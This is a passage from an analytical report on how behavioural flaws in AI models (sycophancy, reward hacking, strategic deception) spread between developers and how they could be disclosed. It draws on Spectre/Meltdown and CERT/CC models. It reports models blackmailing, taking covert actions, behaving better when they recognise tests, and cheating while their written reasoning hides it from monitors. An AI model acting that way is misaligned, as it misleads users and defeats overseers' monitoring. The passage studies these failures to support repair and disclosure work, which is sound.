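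Experiments mostly support this. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models built on different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. OLMo students trained by a Qwen teacher that preferred cats named cats in 1.7 percent of answers, compared with 1.5 percent without the training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for skills. Its teacher had become good at counting letters. Training on that teacher's ordinary answers to unrelated instructions raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27 percent to 60 percent, but had no measurable effect on Nemotron, a model from Nvidia.

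A preference can sometimes pass between different models, though more weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used very small models so they could vary the starting parameters and the pretraining data separately. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, 14 percent did, and the typical increase among those students fell from 35 percentage points to 2.5. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters in place of the full model, so LoRA alone cannot explain the effect.

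These experiments matter for disclosure because they show that a derivative model may inherit a flaw even if its developer deletes every visible example of it from the training data. The trait in the experiments, an animal preference, is harmless, and developers don't train commercial chatbots on number sequences.

### Sycophancy and blackmail inherited from a teacher

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a case in a released model, OLMo-3-7B from the Allen Institute. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then had a simulated user insist that it was wrong. The model gave in 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. Later reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

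Much of the preference data came from two Alibaba models. Qwen3-32B wrote the answers labeled as better, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote those labeled as worse. The larger model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic. When Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate was 35 percent. When they swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Swapping labels isn't a practical fix, because the model would also learn to write worse answers. Across 15 retrained models, the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the two models that wrote the answers predicted the retrained model's rate fairly well.

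None of the training examples showed a model giving in to a user. Only 4 percent had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. The researchers scored each example for its likely contribution to sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 of the highest-scoring ones, but this had little effect. The tendency seems to come from small contributions across the whole dataset.

This result is the clearest evidence that sycophancy can pass between models from different organizations, and it makes responsibility harder to assign. The flaw came partly from Alibaba's models, but repairing OLMo was in the Allen Institute's power, not Alibaba's. The Allen Institute could have paired different teachers, but it would have needed to know that the pairing was the problem, and it could not have learned this from the data itself.

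Google found a comparable pattern between its own models. For Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, researchers had several models answer 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers. The traits they studied included blackmail in a fictional office scenario and refusing to believe that the year is 2026. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, and largely vanished when the answers came from Olmo's original data or from the Chinese models Kimi and GLM.

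The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. They identified 540 role-play prompts for blackmail and 734 prompts mentioning a date for the date trait. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect, because the remaining answers still conveyed the trait. Keeping the prompts but replacing their answers with another model's removed it. So a notice that just recommends deleting the bad examples could be poor advice. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying the answer is wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

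### Tracing a derivative's parent

In the example of the eight chatbots, the researcher can start by running the same test on the ninth organization's own model. If that model endorses the false belief in a quarter of conversations, the two derivatives probably inherited the tendency. If it does so in 5 percent, their extra training probably added it. OLMo kept its sycophancy through a further stage of training, and the Gemini models kept most of their traits, so a company shouldn't assume that a little fine-tuning on its own data will remove a flaw the parent model had. Merging, which combines the parameters of several related models, is less predictable, and researchers can't infer the merged model's rate from the rates of the models that went into it.

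This check only works when someone knows the parent. If both models' parameters are public, anyone can compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only slightly, so most derivatives remain recognizably close to their parents, while models that started from separate random parameters have little in common. If a company offers its model only through a website, outsiders can't see the parameters and can only look for telltale wording and unusual mistakes. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the student may have completely different parameters from the teacher.

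Developers can investigate more thoroughly because they have the training records. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. A company could use a similar method to answer a notice, but the finder would have to take the answer largely on trust.

The experiments suggest that reward hacking spreads mainly horizontally. Each developer's training tasks have their own loopholes, which that developer must close, although companies that train on the same public tasks share some loopholes. Sycophancy spreads horizontally through each company's raters, and also from one model to another through copied answers or parameters. The evidence on strategic deception is thinner. Blackmail passed between two Gemini models, but blackmail is a different behavior, and both models came from one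 company. A researcher who has only the test rates should therefore treat a shared flaw as horizontal when deciding whom to notify, and add an upstream organization when there is specific evidence of a parent model.

### Four attempts at repair

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is the best-known repair of sycophancy. The company released the update in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. Over the next two days, users posted examples of the model extravagantly praising bad ideas. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On April 28, it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

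In the longer explanation, OpenAI said the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra reward, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and it released the update.

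The episode took less than a week, with no private notice or embargo. Public complaints alerted OpenAI, and the publicity did no obvious harm. But OpenAI had an earlier version to restore, and restoring it removed only the sycophancy that the update had added. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues tested, was already more agreeable than human advisers.

OpenAI has also tried to train deception out of its models. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published the results of teaching o3 and o4-mini written rules against deception and having them reason about the rules before acting. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding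 relevant information, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Some of the drop may come from evaluation awareness, because the models recognized tests more often after the training, and recognizing a test made them behave better.

Anthropic's 2025 experiments found blackmail in models from many companies, and Anthropic has since worked on removing it from its own. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of trials, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so on that test. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that training a model directly on scenarios like the test improved its score on the test but not on separate audits, which is a reason to distrust simple repairs. Training it to advise people who face ethical dilemmas, a task very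 unlike the test, cut misbehavior on one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Anthropic's training did not change other companies' models, and Google DeepMind still found blackmail in the Gemini models it studied.

In the fourth attempt, AI agents did the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, let agents propose training methods and data for small open models, test them on public benchmarks and try again. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the agents had found fixes for all ten failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy, without making the models less capable. The fixes also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers' ideas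 closed 20 percent. A model that deceives in 40 percent of cases would therefore do so in 6 percent with the agents' methods and 32 percent with the human researchers' ideas.

This is encouraging for the makers of small open-weight models, who may not have a safety team. It is also a reason to give every affected developer the test as well as the result, since the agents depended on benchmarks they could run repeatedly. But a method that fixes one model may not work on another. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced an OpenAI method for training good conduct on OpenAI's own GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on two models from other developers. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

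### Repairs that only hide the flaw

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of cheating. A developer might penalize any reasoning that mentions a cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google did this by accident in a small training run unconnected with any released model, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning.

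Vincent Cheng (2026) reproduces the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

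Suppose the model had cheated 1,000 times at the start and mentioned 888 of the cheats. If the number of cheats grew by 26 percent, it would have cheated 1,260 times at the end and mentioned about 801 of them. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown a 10 percent decline in cheating, even though cheating had increased.

Golechha and colleagues found something similar with a different penalty, a common one that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behavior. When the penalty was high, one of their Olmo models still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic has also let training affect written reasoning by mistake. It also warns that discarding models that visibly cheat may favor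 models that cheat in ways that are harder to see.

These results affect what a researcher should send to companies. A company that receives all of the test conversations could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and its score would improve even if its users were no better off. The researcher could give each company half of the conversations for diagnosis and keep the other half for retesting. It also seems reasonable to ask whether the company penalized the model's written reasoning as part of the repair, although outsiders would usually have to take the company's word for it.

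### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone within about a day because the model ran on computers it controlled. An open-weight model runs wherever someone has saved a copy. The ninth organization can take the file off its website and publish a better version, but it cannot change or switch off copies people already have, and it may not know who has them. Some of those people will have fine-tuned or merged the model and published the result under another name.

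The two companies with derivatives would then have to repeat their own training on the corrected version and test it again, much as a phone maker must rebuild its software after a change to Android. They might prefer to apply the repair directly to the models they already have, if the ninth organization publishes its method and training data. Either way, old copies will stay in use, and users of those copies are served better by a public warning that names the affected versions than by a longer embargo. (Whether companies that modify a model have legal duties of their own is a separate matter.)

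### What "fixed" could mean

Repairing a tendency is unlikely to bring its rate to exactly zero, and no test could prove that it had. If a model passes 300 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. Even at a rate of 0.4 percent, a service that runs a million tasks a day would produce 4,000 covert actions daily if ordinary tasks led to them as often as the tests do, though most presumably don't.

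A workable definition would be a threshold that the finder and the company agree on before the repair. Suppose they choose 10 percent, and the company reports that its chatbot now endorses false beliefs 8 percent of the time, down from 25 percent. If the 8 percent comes from 100 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 15 percent, so the true rate might still be above the threshold. With 1,000 conversations, the interval runs from 6.5 to 9.8 percent, and the company has met the threshold.

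The agreement needs a second measure, because a chatbot that contradicts everyone would never be sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish agreeing with an invalid claim from pushing back against a valid one. A fix that reduces one of these errors by increasing the other only changes which users get bad advice. The company would also have to repeat both measurements whenever it replaces the model.

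## How Spectre, Meltdown and other multi-company security flaws were disclosed

In 2017 three rival processor makers learned that their chips shared a weakness. They and dozens of other organizations then spent seven months preparing fixes in secret. The House Energy and Commerce Committee staff's *Cybersecurity Strategy Report* (2018) called this the largest coordinated disclosure then known. Because Congress questioned the companies afterward, outsiders know much more about who told whom than in most cases.

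### A design idea that rivals shared

A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from memory. To avoid waiting, it predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, it throws the results away, but the data it fetched along the way stays in the cache, a small memory that the processor can read very quickly.

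An attacker can use these leftovers to recover passwords and encryption keys, one byte at a time. Suppose a malicious program gets the processor to speculatively read a secret byte and then load one of 256 memory locations depending on the byte's value. If the value is 83, the contents of location 83 end up in the cache. The program then times how long each location takes to read, and the fastest one reveals the byte. Google (2018) found that an attack from one virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, could access the memory of another on the same server. Cloud companies rent out such machines to unrelated customers.

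The Project Zero researcher who reported the flaws described three variants (Horn, 2018). One, called Meltdown, lets a program read memory reserved for the operating system. The other two, called Spectre, make a program expose its own data.

Processor makers had all adopted speculation because it makes chips faster, so the weakness came from the technique itself rather than from a shared part. However, Arm, which designs processors for other companies to make, told senators that the vast majority of chips based on its processors were unaffected (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*).

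The flaws also affected several layers of computer systems. Dodson explained in *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* that companies had to change operating systems, applications and microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that its maker can update. CERT/CC analyst Art Manion testified at the same Senate hearing that only redesigned hardware would fully resolve most of the flaws (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018).

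### Seven months of secrecy

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. Under Project Zero's usual 90-day limit, the details would have become public at the end of August. Intel (2018) told Congress that Project Zero moved the date to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies developing fixes. Intel then required the customers it had informed about the flaws to keep the information confidential until that day.

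The work began badly, as people from Google, Microsoft and Red Hat recalled in TechTarget's *Lessons learned from Meltdown and Spectre disclosure process* (2018). The chipmakers assumed that Horn had told Google's incident response team, but the team heard nothing until mid-July. Nobody included web browsers in the repair effort until late October, when Microsoft showed that an attack could work through one. The chipmakers seldom talked to each other, and other companies dealt with them separately. The main participants first met in person in early November, five months into the embargo. Eric Doerr of Microsoft called the meeting a turning point and praised a Google engineer for explaining a software fix to competitors. Matt Linton of Google said that the participants had all been afraid to talk to one another until then.

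Information about the flaws began to appear in public that same month, according to Manion. Preparing the fix helped reveal them, because outsiders worked out that operating system developers were writing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw, as described in SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. A technology news site published a story on January 2, and the companies released the details on January 3, six days earlier than planned.

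### Who knew, and when

The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) describes a leaked Intel memo, which suggests that Intel notified one group of computer makers on November 29. Other dates come from the companies themselves.

| Who | When they learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | June 1, 2017 | Horn |
| Companies that design their own chips on Arm's architecture | Within the next 10 days | Kim |
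| Google's incident response team | Mid-July | TechTarget |
| Some computer makers | November 29 | The Register |
| Red Hat | End of November | TechTarget |
| Companies that make chips Arm has fully designed | January 2018 | Kim |
| CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team | January 3, 2018, from the public release | Intel |

Arm told its two groups of customers at different times because they had different work to do. Companies that designed their own chips had to check those designs and write their own fixes, because Arm didn't know the details. Companies using Arm's finished designs only needed Arm's fix. This is the difference between horizontal and vertical spread, and a reasonable rule is to give the most time to companies that must write their own fixes.

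Most of the US government got no warning. According to MeriTalk (2018), Senator John Thune, who chaired the hearing, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before January 3 and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help. A Department of Homeland Security official told The Wall Street Journal that staff had learned of the flaws from the news. That seems to conflict with IBM's account, unless IBM told a different agency or its message never reached the people responsible.

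Smaller cloud companies were also unprepared. The Journal's article, which Fox Business reprinted as *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce almost immediately that their cloud customers were largely protected. Bryan Cantrill of Joyent, a smaller provider, complained that others had a six-month head start. The embargo therefore affected competition as well as security, because customers worried about the flaws had a reason to move to the largest providers.

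The same article named Lenovo and Alibaba as companies that Intel told before it told the US government. Lenovo acknowledged working on the flaws before January 3 and said a nondisclosure agreement covered Intel's information. The evidence about Alibaba came from one unnamed person. In CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*, Thune said the Senate committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew early. So the basic report is well supported, at least if "the US government" means Homeland Security.

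Stronger versions of the claim are less certain. Senator Bill Nelson, quoted by Bay News 9 (2018), said Intel had been notifying customers, including Chinese ones, for seven months before it told the U.S. government, but the leaked memo suggests some computer makers had only about five weeks' warning. A former National Security Agency employee thought it nearly certain that the Chinese government knew, because Chinese authorities monitor such conversations. However, the security researchers the Journal consulted had no evidence that anyone had misused the information.

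### Faulty and slow patches

Seven months wasn't enough to produce reliable fixes. Intel's microcode updates made computers unstable. Microsoft's first Meltdown fix for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 let any user read the operating system's memory and take full control of the machine, which was worse than the original flaw. Another Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting. Manion's list also includes antivirus programs that broke, Lenovo computers running SUSE Linux that stopped working, Dell systems that behaved unpredictably and a Pulse VPN client that could no longer connect.

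Even the updates that worked made processors slower, because clearing the traces of speculation takes time. Most individuals wouldn't notice, but a company with busy servers might have to buy more. Manion suggested that individual users might gain little security from the updates, and that operators of industrial control systems should not install them without significant testing.

Companies outside the embargo could begin that testing only after the flaws were public. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, was still testing a fix for its customers on January 19. US-CERT also had no time to study the problem. It first pointed users to an advisory that said only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and later told them to install patches.

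In July 2018 the chairs of two congressional committees wrote to CERT/CC about companies describing patches as available in a way that could lead users to think they were already protected. The same confusion could easily arise with AI models if a developer announces a less sycophantic model while businesses keep serving an older version to their customers.

### The case for secrecy and the objections

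Intel gave Congress several reasons for telling few others about the flaws. It knew of no attacks using them. Only companies that could help build, test or install fixes needed the details, and each additional recipient made a leak more likely. Intel also argued that industrial control systems faced little risk because most of them don't run unfamiliar software. It had planned to brief governments before January 9, but the flaws leaked before it did.

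The House committee's main concern was that operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, had too little time to test the patches. Testing often takes them weeks or months, and this release gave them hours or days. Intel had answered that telling operators earlier would not have helped anyone develop fixes faster. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the time operators needed for testing.

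Nobody had clear responsibility for telling governments. Google let the companies it notified decide whom else to tell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. Linton said the chipmakers "owned the embargo" and that he had pushed for them to include more organizations. If a researcher sends the same report to eight AI companies, each could similarly assume that somebody else will warn the public.

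Thune called the late and missing notices a big mistake. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to consider requiring the government's equipment suppliers to report vulnerabilities promptly. But Thune hoped the industry would change without a law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Manion also preferred a return to voluntary notice.

Some companies did change how they disclosed flaws. Before a fourth variant became public in May 2018, Arm briefed Homeland Security and gave affected makers of chips it had fully designed about a month's notice. CERT/CC also took part, and CERT/CC (2018) lists AMD as notified on May 4.

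It's hard to know how much protection the secrecy provided. Kim noted that researchers had seen a rise in malicious code using the flaws only after publication, which suggests the embargo held attackers back. But Arm had no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the flaws, so some attackers could have used them earlier unnoticed.

### Manion's advice to the Senate

Manion told senators that disclosure between one finder and one vendor is largely a solved problem, but disclosure among many vendors is not. He recommended following the supply chain and notifying organizations in three tiers. The first tier is the organizations that made the flawed component and can fix it, in this case Intel, AMD and Arm. The second is companies that build on the component, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple with their operating systems. The third, which is rarely necessary, can include large cloud services,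 the networks people need to download patches, and operators of critical infrastructure.

The more organizations know about a flaw, the shorter the embargo must be. Suppose each organization has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret in any month, independently of the others. With ten organizations, the chance of a leak over six months is about 45 percent. With fifty, it is 39 percent in a single month. Manion doubted that a case as big as Spectre and Meltdown could stay secret for long, and Doerr was astonished that it had stayed quiet for six months with thousands of people involved.

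Shorter embargoes don't remove the fairness problem, since a coordinator will still miss some vendors and keep others waiting. CERT/CC responds by notifying more organizations than the chipmakers did and accepting a greater risk of leaks. Manion said that in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, he knew of only a few leaks by organizations CERT/CC had told, and none by the US government's own response teams. This record is reassuring, but most of those cases were much less newsworthy than a flaw in nearly every computer.

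Vendors had also given fairness as a reason for not telling governments, and Manion took the concern seriously. Governments buy products and regulate the companies that make them, and it isn't obvious which governments a company should trust. He suggested choosing those that will keep the information secret and use it only for defense. Microsoft already had a program that gave qualified governments five days' notice, but Spectre and Meltdown leaked six days before the planned disclosure date, so that notice would have come too late.

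Manion judged the process "reasonably successful" overall because competitors had cooperated and large companies had protected many users at once. He thought the companies had followed accepted practice but tried too hard to prevent a leak, and at the hearing he said they had probably waited too long to tell Homeland Security. His approval carries some weight because the companies had left CERT/CC out. But he mainly judged whether the companies cooperated and delivered fixes, and Joyent and DigitalOcean might have chosen a different standard.

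Manion did not think a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case. CERT/CC already shares some reports with coordinators linked to the governments of Japan, Finland and the Netherlands, and he suggested making such a network more formal. Another possibility was an independent charity or business, because vendors may be unwilling to work with a body tied to a government. Longpre and Appel's proposed AI Disclosure Coordination Center could run into both problems. There are far fewer leading AI developers than software vendors, so a single center might be able to coordinate with the large companies, but probably not with everyone who adapts an open-weight model.

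### KRACK, Log4Shell and forgotten fixes

KRACK was a weakness in WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, and many makers of phones, computers and routers had to fix their own software. Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered it, told the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, in July. They disliked holding back a finished patch, and Vanhoef let them release it quietly at the end of August, almost seven weeks before the public announcement. He later regretted this, because someone could have worked out the flaw from the patch, and he decided to tell OpenBSD's developers closer to publication in future. Manion mentioned KRACK as an example of why coordinators sometimes withhold a report from a vendor that won't accept a long embargo.

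The opposite problem occurs when a fix is known but competitors ignore it. FIRST gives an example from the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. In 1999, one program for this system included a defense against forged answers. People discussed its importance on public mailing lists, but many other programs lacked it until 2008, when a practical attack made the danger obvious. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a good fix for sycophancy and find years later that its competitors had never tried it.

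Log4Shell, discovered in 2021, is an example of vertical spread. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that programmers had built into a huge number of products to record what their software was doing. A researcher at Alibaba's cloud division reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintained the library. Attackers were exploiting it widely within hours after it became public in December, and the first fix was incomplete. Every company whose products contained Log4j had to update them, but many did not know which products those were. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for not telling the ministry promptly, so the question of which government to tell also arises outside the United States.

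Companies that build on a shared component can receive a fix without knowing it. FIRST describes a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that its maintainers fixed in June 2015 but did not recognize as a vulnerability until May 2016. Companies that installed the full new version were protected from it eleven months before those that copied only the labeled security fixes. Developers of derivative AI models could likewise miss unannounced improvements if they repair an old model without moving to the newer parent model.

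### FIRST on leaks and coordinators

If details of a vulnerability leak early, FIRST advises the vendor to prioritize the fix and contact the finder to learn how much is public. The vendor should also tell users about any temporary protection, even one that makes the product work less well, and later investigate how the leak happened. Groups that share vulnerability reports can expel a member who breaks their trust.

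When so many vendors are involved that secrecy is difficult, FIRST suggests a partial public notice, much like the ones Project Zero has tried. The notice can also give the flaw's worst likely effect, so that others can get staff and testing systems ready. In 2016, for instance, OpenSSL's maintainers announced five days ahead that they would release fixes for several serious flaws. The announcement gave thousands of companies time to prepare and revealed little to attackers.

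When a finder has told only one company, FIRST recommends that the finder or the company pass the report to a coordinator. The coordinator can look for other affected vendors, including competitors the finder has never heard of. It can also give an independent technical opinion when the finder and vendor disagree, which would be useful if a company disputed its sycophancy rate. If several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead.

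### Comparing chip flaws with behavioral flaws

The processor case and the example of the eight chatbots differ on four points that affect when to notify companies and the public.

| | Spectre and Meltdown | Sycophancy in the eight chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm require an attacker? | Yes, one who can run code on the computer | No |
| Can anyone list who must act? | Mostly | Only the companies whose models someone has tested or traced |
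| Can anyone test the fix? | Yes, by repeating the attack and checking for side effects | Only by measuring rates |
| Had the harm begun before the report? | Not as far as anyone knew | Yes, in ordinary conversations |

If one of the eight companies made its chatbot less sycophantic before the others did, it might embarrass them, but it wouldn't put their users in more danger, because there would be no attacker to learn from the fix. A coordinator would therefore have little reason to leave out a company that refused to wait. One exception could be a shopping agent that agrees with any confident claim about a product, which a dishonest seller might exploit. That flaw would also be a vulnerability, and a short embargo on the exact wording that exploits it might be justified.

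Listing the right companies was difficult even for chip flaws. Linton used fairly objective criteria, such as whether a company maintained an operating system or designed processors, yet the group overlooked browsers for months. Under Manion's tiers, the ninth organization and the six companies that trained their own models would come first, followed by the two companies with derivative models. Businesses that build the chatbots into their own products, such as a health advice service, might come last. People who had downloaded and altered the ninth organization's model would still need a public notice.

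The two cases are most alike in testing, because passing one test does not show that a repair is complete in either case. An engineer can run a Spectre attack on a patched computer and see whether it still reveals the secret, while testing a chatbot takes many conversations and an agreed threshold. But researchers announced two more Spectre variants the day before the Senate hearing, and several patches had created new problems. A hurried change to a chatbot could similarly make it contradict users who are right. This is a good reason to give companies some time before they release a repair, but not necessarily to delay telling the public about the flaw.

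FIRST recommends an embargo only when there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it. In June 2017 the chipmakers could reasonably believe that neither was true of Spectre and Meltdown. An embargo as long as theirs would leave users of the eight chatbots without a warning for seven months.

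## Formal models of disclosure applied to a behavioral flaw

Manion judged the Spectre and Meltdown disclosure mainly by whether the companies had cooperated and delivered fixes. Householder and Spring (2022), also at CERT/CC, proposed a more exact standard in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky*. They treat each vulnerability as a sequence of six events and ask whether real cases follow a good order more often than they would by chance. A longer version, *A State-Based Model for Multi-Party Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (MPCVD)* (2022), extends this to cases with several vendors. Their model spells out the usual reasons for secrecy, so each reason can be checked separately against the case of a sycophantic chatbot.

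### Six events in 70 possible orders

Three of the events concern the fix: the vendor learns of the vulnerability, the vendor has a fix ready, and someone deploys the fix. The other three events are the public learning of the vulnerability, someone publishing an exploit (working instructions or code for attacking the vulnerability), and someone observing attacks.

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but the rules in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* allow only 70. A vendor can't prepare a fix for a vulnerability it doesn't know about, and nobody can deploy a fix that isn't ready. If the public learns of the vulnerability before the vendor does, the vendor learns of it immediately afterward. If an exploit appears before the public knows of the vulnerability, the public learns of it immediately afterward.

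CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* sets out twelve preferences among these orders. Under nine of them, each of the three steps toward a fix should come before public awareness, before a published exploit and before attacks. Under two more, the public should learn of the flaw before an exploit appears and before attacks begin. Under the last, an exploit should be published before attacks begin, because attackers have a greater advantage when attacks come first. Only one order satisfies all twelve: vendor aware, fix ready, fix deployed, public aware, exploit public, attacks observed. The worst order, which starts with attacks and ends with the fix, satisfies none.

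### Comparing real cases with chance

A good order of events can come from luck, so Householder and Spring need to estimate how often that would happen. CERT/CC's *A Random Walk through CVD States* assumes that each possible next event is equally likely. At the start, the vendor could learn of the flaw, the public could learn of it, an exploit could appear, or attacks could begin, so each has a 25 percent chance of happening first.

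How far the vendor gets before the public learns of a flaw illustrates the calculation. Attacks don't affect this, so they can be left out. At each step, three events are equally likely. The vendor advances, the public learns of the flaw, or an exploit appears and informs the public. The vendor therefore has a one-in-three chance of learning of the flaw before the public does, a one-in-nine chance of also having a fix ready by then, and a one-in-27 chance, or 3.7 percent, of also seeing the fix deployed by then. This is the lowest probability for any of the twelve preferred orderings in CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories*. The highest is 75 percent, for the vendor learning of the flaw before attacks begin. CERT/CC treats the rarer orderings as better evidence of skill.

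If an ordering occurs with frequency f in real cases and f₀ by chance, the skill score is

α = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

A score of 0 means the ordering occurs no more often than it would by chance, and 1 means it always occurs. CERT/CC's *Benchmarking CVD* gives an example where fixes come before attacks in 95 percent of cases, compared with 18.75 percent by chance, for a score of 0.94. The 95 percent comes from an estimate that only about 5 percent of cataloged vulnerabilities are both present in organizations and exploited by attackers. The high score might therefore reflect skilled vendors, or just attackers ignoring most vulnerabilities. CERT/CC acknowledges this problem and says it can't readily test the assumption that events are equally likely.

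The first real test used Microsoft's patches from March 2017 to May 2020. According to CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild*, Microsoft had a fix ready before the public knew about the flaw in 2,610 of 2,694 cases. CERT/CC gives the overall skill score as 0.969, but that is the success rate. The formula gives 0.965, a difference that hardly matters when the success rate is this high.

Other vendors seem to do much worse. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, used cloud servers to record attacks on 63 vulnerabilities in the products of 40 vendors. The average skill score across nine orderings was 0.37. A fix was ready before the public knew in 13 percent of cases, barely above the 11 percent expected by chance. (They counted a rule for detecting the attack as the fix, not the vendor's own patch, so the comparison with Microsoft is loose.)

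Pauley and colleagues also object that the model leaves out how long each stage lasts. They found that protection was available before the first attack for only 56 percent of the vulnerabilities, but it often came only a few days late. Protection was available before 95 percent of the individual attacks.

### Vultron

*Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) builds the six events into a protocol, a set of rules for what participants in a case tell each other and when. It links three processes. In the first, each participant tracks its own handling of the report, from receipt and validation to acceptance, deferral or closure. In the second, all participants negotiate a single embargo, which they can propose, accept, reject, revise or end. The third records which of the six events have happened, with 32 possible combinations. Participants must not start an embargo once the public knows of the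 vulnerability, an exploit is public or there is evidence of attacks. If participants want embargoes of different lengths, the shortest takes effect first. A finder who proposes 90 days and a vendor who wants 30 already agree on the first 30, and can use that time to negotiate the rest.

When a case has several vendors, each has its own record of whether it is aware, whether its fix is ready and whether that fix is deployed, while the other three events are common to all. Vendors will rarely have their fixes ready at the same time. CERT/CC's *Measuring and Benchmarking MPCVD* considers a case in which four of five vendors have a fix. The usual practice is to follow the majority, after considering how many users the fifth vendor has and how much risk they face. CERT/CC would judge the whole case by the vendors' median skill score and by how little their scores vary, so that a good average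 doesn't hide the fact that one vendor's users were left unprotected.

### The six events for three behavioral flaws

Most of the events have a rough equivalent for AI models.

| Event | Sycophancy | Reward hacking | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor aware | The developer receives a rate for a specific version | The developer learns which shortcuts its agent takes | The developer receives cases where the model's statements contradict its reasoning |
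| Fix ready | A new version is under the agreed limit and still accepts correct claims | A new version is under the limit on unfamiliar shortcuts too | A new version deceives less, even when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Fix deployed | The new version replaces the old one for users | The same, including for businesses with their own harness | The same, including in customer service and sales agents |
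| Public aware | Users learn to check advice that agrees with them | Users learn that passing tests may not mean working code | Users learn which kinds of statement to verify |
| Exploit public | Usually nothing | Occasionally, a way to plant a tempting shortcut | Usually nothing |
| Attacks observed | No attack, but users act on bad advice | No attack, but users rely on faulty work | No attack, but users act on a lie |

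Deploying a fix works differently for hosted and open-weight models. CERT/CC distinguishes vendors that can install their own fixes from those that can only create them. A company that hosts a chatbot is in the first group, and the developer of an open-weight model is mostly in the second.

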